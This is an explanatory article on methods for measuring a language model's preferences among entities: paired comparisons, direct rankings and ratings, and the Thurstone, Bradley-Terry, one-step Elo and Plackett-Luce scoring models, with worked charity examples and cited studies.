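# Paired Comparisons and Direct Rankings as Measures of a Language Model's Preferences

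## What does it mean to measure a language model's preferences?

Measuring a language model's preferences means asking it to compare, order or score a set of things, usually many times, and turning its answers into numbers that show which ones it tends to favour. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models trained further to hold a conversation. An *entity* is anything the model has to compare or judge, such as a charity, a country, a company, a religion or a news outlet. A *prior attitude* is the leaning toward an entity that a model shows before anything in the conversation has given it a reason. For example, a model has a prior attitude if, when asked to choose between two charities with no facts about either, it picks the same one nine times in ten regardless of their order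 in the question. "Preference" here means only a regular pattern in a model's answers and implies nothing about feelings or inner wishes.

### Sampling and fresh sessions

A language model does not hold one fixed answer to each question. It produces text in small units called tokens, and at every step it computes a raw score, or logit, for each token it could write next. Software converts the logits into probabilities and draws one token at random according to them. Suppose the only possible answers are A and B, with logits a and b. The chance of A is then

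P(A) = e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T))

where T, the temperature, is a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. If A's logit is 1 higher than B's and T is 1, the model answers A about 73% of the time. Halving T raises that to 88%, and as T approaches zero the model answers A every time.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that, for single-token choices, this rule is the conditional logit model that economists use for human choice. In that model, each option has a systematic utility plus random noise, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. The match is a mathematical identity, so it holds whatever influences the logits. A bias toward the letter A raises a logit just as a preference for the charity labeled A does. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, its choices can also vary because different reasoning can lead to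 a different final token.

One answer is therefore weak evidence. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) record the probability that a model picks one option over another. In the conference version, they put each pair to the model 20 times, ten in each order, because an option's place in the prompt can shift the answer. Even 20 answers give only a rough estimate. If the true rate is 70%, the standard error is about ten percentage points. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) used deterministic decoding, which always takes the most likely token, so an option the model would otherwise choose 51% of the time gives the same result as one it would choose 99% of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) observe in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a user receives only one sampled response, which puts the user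 in a worse position than either group of researchers.

A model's answer can depend on the conversation as well as on the draw. Using a chatbot ordinarily changes only the text the model is given, not the model itself. A new conversation contains nothing from earlier ones unless the product has a memory feature that copies notes across. A *fresh session* is a new conversation that contains nothing from earlier questions. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversational memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. In practice, a model that has just ranked a charity first may recommend it a minute later because the ranking is still in the conversation. To avoid this, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*,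 a study from the UK AI Security Institute, asked for preferences and tested behaviour in entirely separate queries.

### Three ways of asking

A researcher can use three formats to ask a language model about four invented charities. Harbour Meals runs food banks, Clearwell Trust digs wells, Lantern Fund buys library books and Second Kennel rehomes dogs.

| Format | Example question | What one answer supplies |
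|---|---|---|
| Paired comparison | Which of these two charities do you prefer, Harbour Meals or Clearwell Trust? Reply with the name only. | Which of the two is ahead |
| Direct ranking | Put these charities in order, from the one you prefer most to the one you prefer least: Harbour Meals, Clearwell Trust, Lantern Fund, Second Kennel. | A complete order of all four |
| Direct rating | On a scale from 0 to 100, how favourably do you regard Harbour Meals? Reply with a number only. | A number for one charity |

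Covering all four charities once takes six paired comparisons, one ranking or four ratings. For n entities there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the 72 entities Slama and colleagues used made 2,556 pairs. Turning the paired choices into scores also requires counting wins or fitting a statistical model such as the Thurstone or Bradley-Terry model. But paired comparisons can expose contradictions that a single ranking can't, such as a model picking Clearwell over Harbour, Harbour over Lantern, and Lantern over Clearwell.

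The example comparison is a *forced choice*: it doesn't allow answers such as "equal" or "it depends". Researchers force the choice because models often decline to pick. But the model then names one charity whether it prefers it strongly, slightly or not at all. When Mahajan and colleagues let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to comparisons between abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, between 48% and 100% of the answers were neutral, depending on the model. That study compared values rather than charities, but the range is wide enough to make any forced answer suspect until someone has checked how often the model would have declined to pick.

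To compare the orders that two methods produce, researchers mostly use the *Spearman correlation*, written ρ. It runs from −1 for a reversed order, through 0 for no relation, to 1 for an identical one. Without ties the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the gap between an entity's places in the two orders. Say the pairs put the charities in the order Clearwell, Harbour, Lantern, Kennel, while the ranking swaps the top two. The gaps are 1, 1, 0 and 0, their squares add up to 2, and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8. That sounds high, but with only four entities a random shuffle does at least as well one time in six, which is one reason to measure dozens of entities. Spearman correlation also takes no account of distance. Two methods can agree perfectly on the order while one puts the charities almost level and the other puts them far apart.

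### Stated and revealed preference

All three formats collect *stated* preferences, the ones a model gives when asked. Economists contrast these with *revealed* preferences, which they infer from people's choices, because what people say about themselves often differs from what they do. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies the distinction to language models. It defines stated preferences as the principles a model gives in reply to general prompts, and revealed preferences as the patterns in its decisions about concrete, detailed scenarios. In one scenario, the model controlled a trolley heading for five people and had to say whether it should divert the trolley onto one.

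Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, object that this case is still hypothetical, and that the model could not plausibly have believed it was facing such a choice. In their own experiments, the model names one of two tasks on the first line of its response and then has to do it. It might choose between five and ten temperature conversions, or between two questions from Quora. This design removes the gap between naming an option and acting on it. They compare it to experiments in which people are paid according to their choices, but the comparison holds only if having to do a task gives a model a stake in its choice, as money does for a person. The experiments cannot settle whether it does.

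The looser usage remains common. Mahajan and colleagues, for instance, call a model's choices in written moral dilemmas revealed preferences. The strict usage is also hard to apply to preferences among entities, since a model has no money to give to Clearwell Trust and no vote to cast for a country. Such preferences are nearly always stated ones. The closest thing to a revealed preference is *downstream behaviour*, which is what the model does on another task, such as advising a donor or refusing a request, when nobody has asked for its preference.

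### What the wording measures

Researchers use the word "preferences" for the results of different prompts. For paired comparisons, Slama and colleagues asked the model to select the entity with "the most positive impact on the world". For rankings, they asked it to order entities from the one "best for the world overall" to the one that does the least good. Mazeika and colleagues instead described two outcomes and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?"

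Asking which charity has more impact is different from asking which one a model prefers. Judging whether Clearwell Trust has more impact than Second Kennel requires facts (how many people a well serves, how long it lasts, what it costs) and a view on how to weigh human health against the welfare of dogs. A model could answer by repeating whatever charity evaluators tend to write. "Which do you prefer?" leaves the criterion open. A person can believe that Clearwell Trust does more good and still prefer Second Kennel without contradiction, and a model's answers to the two questions may also differ. The wording in *Utility Engineering* is ambiguous in another way. It presents the options as observations about the world, so a model's answer may concern which piece of news would be better rather than which option it would bring about if it could.

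Paired comparisons can measure factual judgments as well as preferences. Chawla and colleagues used them to ask models which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, which of two American cities has the larger population and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. They analysed all four sets of answers with the same mathematics, which suited their purpose of testing whether a single ordering could explain a model's choices. But knowing that Chicago is bigger than Boise doesn't mean that a model values Chicago more. In the car dilemmas, the model chooses the person to sacrifice, so a high score means that the model tends to sacrifice that person.

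### As if, or values?

Researchers disagree about what a regular pattern of answers shows. The cautious reading is that the model behaves *as if* it had an ordering of the entities. Chawla and colleagues adopt this reading and say they imply nothing about the mechanism. Slama and colleagues think their results probably reflect associations learned from training data, not the pursuit of goals. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose and take no position on subjective experience, but in their discussion they go further and say that models have "private" preferences, much as individual humans do.

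Chalmers's term for the cautious reading is "quasi-desire". Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his purely behavioural definition, under which a system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can be interpreted as desiring something. Chalmers grants that this definition is easy to meet, since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map meets it too.

Mazeika and colleagues hold the stronger reading, that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Their main evidence is that the models' choices are coherent. They collected choices among 500 described outcomes, gave each outcome a score, and checked whether the scores predicted choices left out of the fitting. In the conference version, they report that the scores correctly predicted 92% of those choices for OpenAI's GPT-4o, against about 50% for a simulated chooser that answered at random.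 This shows that the answers aren't noise, but it is weaker evidence of values, because accurate answers about city populations would pass the same test. They also specify in the conference version that the values are meaningful "in a decision-theoretic sense", which brings the claim closer to the as-if reading than the rest of the paper's language suggests.

Some philosophical arguments also support the stronger reading. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) surveys theories of belief and desire and finds that almost all of them suggest language agents, which are systems built around a language model, can have both. One is Robert Stalnaker's theory that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever would probably bring it about if one's beliefs were correct. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) appeals to interpretationism, the view that a system really has beliefs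 and desires if they explain its behaviour well. It cites the way models use names to refer to new things, and concludes only that anyone who gives interpretationism some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs and desires. Neither argument shows that a questionnaire is enough to identify a model's desires. Stalnaker's definition requires a disposition to act, and picking a charity's name from a pair is weak evidence of a disposition to help that charity.

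Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider internal representations as well as dispositions to act, and there is now some evidence about the former. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, that predicts which tasks it will choose. They added this direction to the model's activity on the text of one task and subtracted it on the text of the other. Across the range they tested, the chance of the model choosing the first task went from about 1% to about 99%. An as-if ordering would not need any such component. But the same study found that preferences shift with the persona, the character that the model is playing. Preferences under an "evil" persona ran weakly opposite to those of the default assistant, and Gilg and colleagues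 allow that the measured preferences may belong to the persona and not to the model. Congdon similarly objects that if one instruction to play a villain inverts a model's quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, they are closer to predictions about a context than to a lasting psychological state. A report of a measured preference is therefore incomplete unless it states the persona and the prompt that produced it.

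### What a good measure has to pass

The choice of method matters because a model's hidden preferences may bias the advice it gives, and users who never see the scores cannot allow for that bias. Researchers may miss such a preference, or they may mistake an artefact of the questionnaire for a value of the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises the second problem for surveys of models' cultural attitudes, where researchers often assume that a result is a property of the model without checking whether it comes from the design of the survey.

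A measure should be repeatable, so the same questions in fresh sessions should give nearly the same scores. Repeatability isn't enough, because a model that always picks the first name in the prompt would also give repeatable scores. Different methods should also agree. If paired comparisons put Clearwell Trust at the top and ratings put it at the bottom, at least one method is measuring something other than the model's preferences. Slama and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between the orders produced by paired comparisons and direct rankings for five models, though two methods that use the same wording can both be biased by it.

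The scores should not depend on irrelevant features of the prompt, such as which option comes first or whether an option is labelled A or B. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* separates coherence about economic content from invariance to irrelevant features, and reports that some models behaved like textbook rational agents in some respects but were still sensitive to the position of the options. Deciding which features are irrelevant takes some judgement, because some changes in wording, such as replacing "prefer" with "has the most positive impact", change the question.

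Finally, the scores should predict behaviour on tasks where nobody mentions preferences. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) treats this link as something to test, and notes that earlier work found it in donation advice and refusals but only inconsistently in task performance. Scores that are repeatable, agree across methods and stay stable when the labels change can still fail to predict behaviour, in which case they would describe little more than how a model answers questionnaires.

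## How do answers about pairs become a score for each entity?

The simplest way to turn paired comparisons into scores is to count wins. Suppose a researcher asks a model about three charities, A, B and C, ten times per pair. The model picks A over B 8 times, B over C 8 times and A over C 9 times. A has 17 wins from 20 comparisons, B has 10 and C has 3. Their average shares of wins, or Borda scores, are 85%, 50% and 15%.

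The shares put the charities in order, but they depend on which other charities are in the list. If the researcher replaced C with a charity that the model picks more often, A's share would fall although nothing about A had changed. A share of 85% also doesn't give the chance that A beats B. Statisticians deal with both problems by giving each entity a position on a scale and using a rule that converts the gap between two positions into a win rate. The two standard statistical models of this kind date from 1927 and 1952.

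### Thurstone's model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He began from the fact that a person who judges the same pair twice may give two different answers. In his account, the apparent value of a specimen fluctuates from one occasion to the next around a most common value, and the judge picks whichever specimen seems better at that moment. If entity i has mean value μi and standard deviation σi, and the two fluctuations are independent, then

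P(i beats j) = Φ((μi − μj) / √(σi² + σj²))

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. The formula holds because the difference between two independent normal values is also normal, with mean μi − μj and variance σi² + σj², and i wins whenever that difference is above zero.

Treating the two fluctuations as independent is a simplification. Thurstone's full law includes a correlation between them, and he described two effects that could produce one. A judge in a generous mood may see both specimens as better than usual, while an unusually fine specimen can make the one beside it look worse. A language model reads both names in one prompt, so the second effect is possible there too. Mazeika and colleagues use Thurstone's model and assume independence.

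Two pairs with the same win rate can be different distances apart if the standard deviations differ. Thurstone gave an example in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, with three specimens whose perceived excellence varies by different amounts. B beats A in 71% of judgments and C beats B in 71%, yet C is one and a half times as far from B as B is from A. The larger distance produces the same win rate because the judgments of C fluctuate more. If a researcher assumes equal standard deviations, as Thurstone did in the simplest version of his law, the two distances come out equal.

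Thurstone defined the psychological scale as the spacing of specimens that makes mental fluctuations normally distributed. He did not claim to have found that they are, and he wrote that "the psychological scale is at best an artificial construct". The same caution applies to a language model's scores.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Bradley and Terry (1952), in *Rank analysis of incomplete block designs*, proposed a model with one number per entity:

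P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θi − θj)))

A gap of 0 between two scores gives a win rate of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had worked out the same model for chess in the late 1920s (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

Unlike Thurstone's model, Bradley-Terry assumes that the random part of each difference follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than the normal. It therefore allows slightly more upsets between entities that are far apart. It also has no σ, so it treats every entity as equally noisy. In practice, the choice between the logistic and the normal curve seldom matters. Hamilton and colleagues report that the fitted models are usually very similar, and Bradley (1982) reached the same view in a review, *Paired Comparisons*.

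The Bradley-Terry formula has the same form as the rule by which a language model picks between two tokens. That rule holds for any single question, but Bradley-Terry makes the much stronger assumption that an entity has the same score in every comparison. If that assumption holds, halving the temperature doubles the gaps between scores, so scores collected at different temperatures are on different scales.

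The assumption also requires the odds to multiply across pairs. In the example, the model picked A over B at odds of 4 to 1 and B over C at odds of 4 to 1. Under Bradley-Terry, A should beat C at 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. The model picked A over C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time, so no set of scores can reproduce all three results exactly, and the fitted scores have to be a compromise.

### Fitting the example

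The usual method is maximum likelihood, which selects the scores that make the observed answers most probable. The example is easy to solve by hand because it is symmetrical: A won 17 and lost 3, C won 3 and lost 17, and B won as often as it lost. So B can sit at 0, A at some value t and C at −t. At the best fit, A's predicted number of wins equals its actual number:

10 / (1 + e^(−t)) + 10 / (1 + e^(−2t)) = 17

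Solving gives t ≈ 1.25, so the scores are about +1.25, 0 and −1.25. Fitting Thurstone's model with every σ set to 1 gives about +1.03, 0 and −1.03. The units differ, but the predictions are almost the same.

| Pair | Observed win rate | Bradley-Terry | Thurstone, equal σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 78% | 77% |
| B over C | 80% | 78% | 77% |
| A over C | 90% | 92% | 93% |

Bradley's review includes a test of whether such misses are larger than chance would produce. It adds up the squared differences between observed and predicted win rates, each multiplied by the number of comparisons and divided by the variance predicted by the model. For the Bradley-Terry fit here, the total is 0.14 with one degree of freedom. Chance alone would produce a larger value about 70% of the time, so the test gives no reason to reject the model. The spacing of the scores is still uncertain, because the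 standard error of the gap between A and B is about 0.67, more than half the gap.

### The one-step Elo score

Slama and colleagues used Elo ratings, a system that chess federations use to rate players. In ordinary Elo, each game moves points from the loser to the winner, and an unexpected win moves more of them. Ratings then depend on the order of the games, which is awkward when the comparisons have no meaningful order. The researchers avoided this by starting every entity at 1500, adding up all the results and updating once:

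score = 1500 + 32 × (wins − expected wins)

All entities start with a rating of 1500, so the expected number of wins for each is half its comparisons, which here is 10. A won 17, 7 more than expected, so its score is 1500 + 32 × 7 = 1724. B won 10 and stays at 1500. C won 3, so its score falls to 1276.

| Charity | Wins out of 20 | Borda score | Bradley-Terry | One-step Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
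| A | 17 | 85% | +1.25 | 1724 |
| B | 10 | 50% | 0 | 1500 |
| C | 3 | 15% | −1.25 | 1276 |

The one-step score is only a rescaled win count. If every entity takes part in m comparisons, each has m/2 expected wins, and the formula becomes 1500 − 16m + 32 × wins. With m = 20, that is 1180 + 32 × wins. Beating a strong entity adds no more to the score than beating a weak one, because the calculation uses only the starting ratings, which are equal.

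As a result, a gap in scores doesn't mean what it does in chess, where 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1. On the chess scale, A's lead of 224 points over B would imply a win rate of 78%. That looks right, but only by coincidence, because the lead grows with the number of times each pair is asked. If the researcher asked each pair 100 times and got the same percentages, the lead would be 2,240 points. Slama and colleagues calculated a score for each repetition separately and then averaged the scores. In this example, that would give 1522, 1500 and 1478, which is the same order with a tenth of the spread.

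### Why Bradley-Terry keeps the order of the win count

When a researcher asks about every pair equally often, Bradley-Terry scores always give the entities the same order as their win counts.

The likelihood of the answers depends on each θi, and at its maximum a small change in θi makes no difference. Let wi be the total wins of entity i, nij the number of times the researcher asked about i and j, and pij the predicted chance that i beats j. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to θi is wi − Σj nij pij. Setting it to zero gives

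wi = Σj nij pij

so each entity's predicted wins equal its actual wins, as they did for A above.

Suppose every nij is the same number n, and A has a higher score than B. A's predicted win rate against any third entity is higher than B's, because the logistic curve always rises. When the two are compared with each other, A's predicted rate is above one half and B's is below it. Each term in A's sum is therefore larger than the matching term in B's, so A has more actual wins. By the same reasoning, equal scores mean equal wins. It follows that the entity with more wins has the higher score.

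Bradley and Terry's example, which Bradley reproduces, shows the result in real data. Two tasters each compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times per pair. Each diet's fitted weight is e^θ, rescaled so that the weights add up to 1. The second taster chose the diets 7, 5 and 3 times, and the weights were 0.53, 0.30 and 0.17. The first taster chose them 1, 7 and 7 times, and the two diets with equal wins received equal weights.

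Under Bradley-Terry, the win totals are a sufficient statistic, so once the number of comparisons per pair is fixed, the scores depend only on these totals. If the model had picked A over B 9 times, B over C 9 times and A over C only 8 times, the totals would still be 17, 10 and 3, and the scores would still be +1.25, 0 and −1.25. But the test of fit would give 3.9 instead of 0.14, a value that chance would exceed only about 5% of the time. Readers can't tell these two cases apart if the scores are published without a check of fit.

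If a study asks about every pair equally often, win counts, one-step Elo and Bradley-Terry all put the entities in the same order, so the choice among them doesn't affect Spearman correlations with other measures. It does affect the spacing between scores. Win counts and one-step Elo compress the extremes because no entity can win more than all its comparisons, whereas Bradley-Terry scores have no upper limit.

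Only part of the proof extends to Thurstone's model. Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, points out that scores and summed predicted win rates have the same order for any curve that always rises, which includes the normal curve when all entities have the same standard deviation (σ). But predicted wins exactly match actual wins only for the logistic curve. When each entity has its own σ, even the predicted win rates can have a different order from the means. Suppose X has a mean of 1 and a σ of 3, Y has a mean of 0.8 and a σ of 0.3, and the remaining entities have means of 0 and σs of 0.3. X has the highest mean but beats each of the remaining entities only 63% of the time, while Y beats them 97% of the time.

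Yamasaki also questions choosing a curve in advance, since the wrong one can distort predictions. Yamasaki proposes starting with a curve such as the logistic, then alternating between estimating the scores and re-estimating the curve, requiring only that the curve never falls. The curve can have flat stretches, so two entities may tie when there is too little data to separate them.

### Missing and uneven comparisons

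The order can change when some pairs are compared more often than others. Bradley's review analyses a taste test of four versions of a food product in which the number of comparisons per pair ranged from 0 to 140.

| Version | Comparisons | Wins | Win rate | Bradley-Terry weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 66 | 26% | 0.108 |
| 2 | 261 | 205 | 79% | 0.519 |
| 3 | 117 | 56 | 48% | 0.229 |
| 4 | 115 | 45 | 39% | 0.143 |

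Version 1 had the second-highest number of wins but the lowest fitted weight. It won often only because the tasters tried it more than twice as often as versions 3 and 4. Dividing wins by comparisons would correct the order here, but this can fail when entities face opponents of different strength. Suppose a model picks Clearwell Trust over Harbour Meals in 12 of 30 comparisons, Second Kennel over Lantern Fund in 27 of 30, and Clearwell over Kennel in 9 of 10. Kennel's win rate is 70% and Clearwell's is 53%, even though the model almost always picks Clearwell over Kennel. Bradley-Terry ranks Clearwell above Kennel because it accounts for the strength of their opponents.

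Answers about pairs can place all the entities on one scale only if the comparisons connect them. If a researcher compares food banks with one another and dog shelters with one another but never a food bank with a dog shelter, the relative position of the two groups is unknown. Hamilton and colleagues cite a stricter condition, that however one divides the entities into two groups, some entity in each group must have beaten some entity in the other at least once. If one group wins every comparison with the other, the best-fitting gap between them is infinite. For example, if A wins all 20 of its comparisons, every increase in its score improves the fit, and the software returns whatever large number it reached when it stopped.

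Bradley considered such cases unusual, but he was writing about people tasting food. Language models often give the same answer every time, especially at low temperature, so an entity could realistically win every comparison. Researchers can keep scores finite by penalizing extreme ones, but the size of the penalty then partly determines how far ahead the top entity appears to be. Win counts are always finite, so they don't need a penalty.

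Refusals can also make the data uneven. Slama and colleagues repeated a question until they got a valid answer, up to 100 times, and excluded it from the Elo calculation if they got none. Excluding a comparison lowers both wins and expected wins, so an entity that provokes many refusals moves towards 1500 whether or not the model tends to choose it. This had little effect in their preference data, where more than 98% of trials were valid.

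If the prompt allows "equal" as an answer, the simplest solution is to count it as half a win for each entity. Alternatively, a statistical model can include a threshold and predict a tie when two entities' scores differ by less than that. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tested the threshold approach on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two chatbots' responses. With a single threshold for all pairs, the errors in predicting ties exceeded 10%. Letting the threshold vary between pairs reduced them by a factor of about 100. Those judges were people, but the result suggests that a single threshold may not describe when a language model calls two entities equal.

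### Scoring 500 outcomes

Doubling the number of entities roughly quadruples the number of pairs, so asking about every pair soon takes many questions. Slama and colleagues compared 72 entities, which make 2,556 pairs, and asking about each pair five times required 12,780 valid answers per model. Mazeika and colleagues studied 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 pairs. Collecting 20 answers per pair would take about 2.5 million answers for each of their 23 models.

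Their outcomes were short descriptions of events, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They combined a pair's answers from both option orders, usually ten in each, into one win rate. They then fitted Thurstone's model, estimating a mean and a variance for every outcome. To limit the cost, they chose the pairs adaptively:

1. They drew a random set of pairs in which every outcome appeared equally often, collected the answers and fitted the model.
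2. For each pair they had not yet asked about, they calculated the gap between the two fitted means and counted how often the two outcomes had already appeared in comparisons.
3. They selected pairs that were low on both measures, so that the next questions concerned outcomes that were close together and had few comparisons. If too few pairs qualified, they relaxed the limits and then filled the batch with random pairs.
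4. They collected the new answers, refitted the model and repeated the process.

Asking mostly about outcomes with similar scores saves questions, because the answers can settle their order. The model's choice between a kayak and an asteroid impact is nearly certain in advance, so asking about it adds little. Mazeika and colleagues report that this method predicted choices more accurately than selecting pairs at random, with the same number of questions. But it makes raw win counts unsuitable, because outcomes mostly face others of similar strength, which pulls all the win rates towards 50%. A fitted model is then needed to find the order of the outcomes as well as the spacing between their scores.

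A prediction for a left-out pair counted as correct if it gave the higher chance to the outcome that the language model chose more often. Accuracy was higher for larger language models. Left-out pairs are a better test than the pairs used for fitting, since a model with two parameters per outcome could partly fit noise. But accuracy doesn't measure how confident each prediction was, so a predicted win rate of 51% counts as correct even if the true rate is 99%. High accuracy is also easier to reach when many outcomes on the list are as far apart as a kayak and an asteroid than when the list is 500 similar charities.

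For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the fitted means at different sampling temperatures had correlations above 0.99. Stretching all the scores by the same factor doesn't change a correlation, so this suggests that temperature has little effect on the order and relative spacing of the scores, but it doesn't show whether the absolute size of the gaps stays the same. The means were more sensitive to the number of samples per prompt than to temperature.

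Some conclusions depend on the spacing of the scores as well as their order. Mazeika and colleagues estimated "exchange rates" by scoring different quantities of the same good, such as lives saved in a particular country, and fitting the curve U = a ln(N) + b, where N is the quantity. They left out goods for which the curve fitted poorly. They then looked for the quantities at which two goods had equal scores, and concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. The exact figure depends on the fitted curve and on the assumptions behind the spacing, because the order of the outcomes alone could only place it between two of the quantities in the questions.

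### The missing zero point

Every scoring model in this section uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to all the Bradley-Terry scores in the example gives 101.25, 100 and 98.75 but leaves the predicted win rates unchanged. Paired comparisons alone therefore cannot show whether a language model regards all three charities as excellent or all three as harmful, because it could give the same answers in either case.

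Researchers have to fix the zero point to get a single set of scores. Ameli and colleagues make the scores average zero, while Bradley and Terry made the weights add up to 1. These choices are conventions, as is the 1500 in the Elo formula. A charity with a score of 1400 is below the list's average, but that doesn't mean the model dislikes it. Its score would rise if the researcher added several charities that the model rarely picks.

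One remedy is to include an option, such as doing nothing, that can serve as zero. Anthropic did this in the system card it published with its Claude 4 models in 2025. Its researchers gave Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks, told it to complete whichever it preferred, and calculated Elo ratings over 75 rounds of comparisons. They set the zero point at the average rating of the "opt out" tasks, such as "Do nothing". Of the harmful tasks, 87.2% fell below it, compared with 7.9% of the tasks with a positive impact. The baseline shows that the model tended to choose doing nothing over most of the harmful tasks, while the ratings alone could have shown only that it chose harmful tasks less often than other tasks.

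The same approach can work for the three charities. Suppose the researcher adds the option "donate to none of them" and compares it with C, and C wins 8 times out of 10. Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a gap of 1.39, so the new option scores 1.39 below C. Setting its score to zero makes all three charities positive, with 3.88 for A, 2.63 for B and 1.39 for C. If the option had instead beaten A 8 times out of 10, their scores would be −1.39, −2.63 and −3.88. The order of the charities and the gaps between them are the same in both cases.

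The meaning of the resulting zero depends on the option that defines it. "Do nothing" is a natural alternative to a task, but a model trained to be helpful may avoid it regardless of the task, which would make ordinary tasks look better liked than they are. The choice is harder for entities. Donating to no charity is a clear alternative to donating to one, but there is no obvious equivalent for a country or a religion. The option also has to match the question. If the question is which charity has the most positive impact, the zero should be an organisation with no impact, and a score below it would mean that the model rates the charity as harmful.

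## How are rankings and ratings asked for directly, and how do they go wrong?

To collect direct rankings, Slama and colleagues told each model to rank every entity on the list, add no others, and put the answer between tags so that a program could find it. They sent the request five times, shuffling the list each time because an entity's position in the prompt can affect its rank in the answer. They took each entity's median rank over the five answers.

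The median limits the effect of one odd answer. If an entity comes 4th, 5th, 5th, 6th and 36th, its median rank is 5, while its mean rank is 11.2. Shuffling a list is a weaker safeguard than swapping the order of a pair, because two questions cover both orders of a pair, while five shuffles show an entity in at most five of the 36 places on a list.

### Missing, repeated and invented names

Researchers have to clean the answers before they can compare ranks. Slama and colleagues accepted a name if at least 80% of its characters matched an entity on the list, which allowed for typing errors and dropped prefixes. They threw out invented names, and when an entity appeared twice they kept its first position. They also asked the models to rank only a random 36 of the 72 entities, because the models couldn't process all 72 in one query.

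Researchers who use language models to order search results run into the same failures. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) lists refusals, repeated documents and rankings that change with the order of the input. *RankLLM* (2025) describes a software package that sorts bad answers into three standard categories: wrong format, repetition and missing documents. *Likert or Not* (2025) reports that models gave answers in the wrong format more often for rankings than for single ratings, which require only one whole number.

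*SortBench* (Herbold, 2025) tested seven models on sorting lists of 2 to 256 numbers or words. All seven dropped and added items when the lists were long. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average of the share of items added and the share missing, so a model that returns exactly the items it received scores 1. On the simplest tasks, scores ranged from 0.69 for DeepSeek-r1 to 0.97 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

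The errors are systematic. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, asked GPT-4.1 to put random selections of US presidents in chronological order. With 25 or 30 names, more than half of the answers left out at least one president. With 40 names, 85% of the answers included a president who wasn't in the prompt. The model most often omitted early presidents such as James K. Polk and most often added recent ones such as Barack Obama. If this happens in preference rankings, models will omit little-known charities more often than famous ones.

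How a researcher handles names missing from a ranking can bias the result. *Likert or Not* puts a missing document in last place, which is a reasonable penalty in a search engine. In a preference study, the same rule would record an omission as a strong dislike. A researcher can instead ignore the missing entity in that repetition, but then every entity that would have ranked below it moves up a place. Asking again until the list is complete avoids both problems but takes a few more queries.

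### Errors in the middle of the list

A ranking can contain all the right items and still be unreliable in the middle. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman also asked GPT-4.1 to order lists of twentieth-century events that it had dated correctly when asked about each one separately. It always ordered two events correctly. With five events it got the whole order right 45% of the time, and with 20 it never did. But the average Spearman correlation with the true order was 0.96 for 20 events and 0.93 for 50. In these longer lists, events were typically three to six places from their correct positions. Across their experiments, errors often clustered in the middle, while the better-known items at the start and end acted as anchors.

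Preferences are probably harder to order than dates, because a model may have no clear preference between many of the entities in the middle. Repeated paired comparisons between them would show win rates near 50%, but a single ranking orders them as definitely as the entities at the top and bottom.

*Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) measured how much a language model's rankings vary between runs. The model ranked the features of a dataset by how interesting they were, 20 times directly and 20 times through paired comparisons. With five features, the direct rankings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.71 with one another, compared with 0.92 for the rankings built from pairs. With seven features, the figures were 0.76 and 0.88. This comparison favours pairs, because even five features make ten pairs, while each direct ranking was a single answer. Taking the median of several direct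 rankings would narrow the gap.

Reasoning before answering removes many of these errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, and GPT-5 at medium or high reasoning effort, ordered lists of up to 43 presidents perfectly. In one example, Claude wrote out the presidents' terms of office in its reasoning and checked names against the list. A model ranking charities can check the names in the same way but has no dates to sort them by. Slama and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum because they wanted automatic responses, so the results for models without reasoning are the better guide to the rankings in that study.

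### Fitting the Plackett-Luce model

Median ranks give an order but no distances. The Plackett-Luce model, which Plackett and Luce introduced independently, turns repeated rankings into scores. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The language model picks its favourite from the whole list, then its favourite from what is left, and so on. At each step, an entity's chance of being picked is proportional to e^θ, where θ is its score. The probability of the order A, B, C is therefore

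P(A, B, C) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB + e^θC) × e^θB / (e^θB + e^θC)

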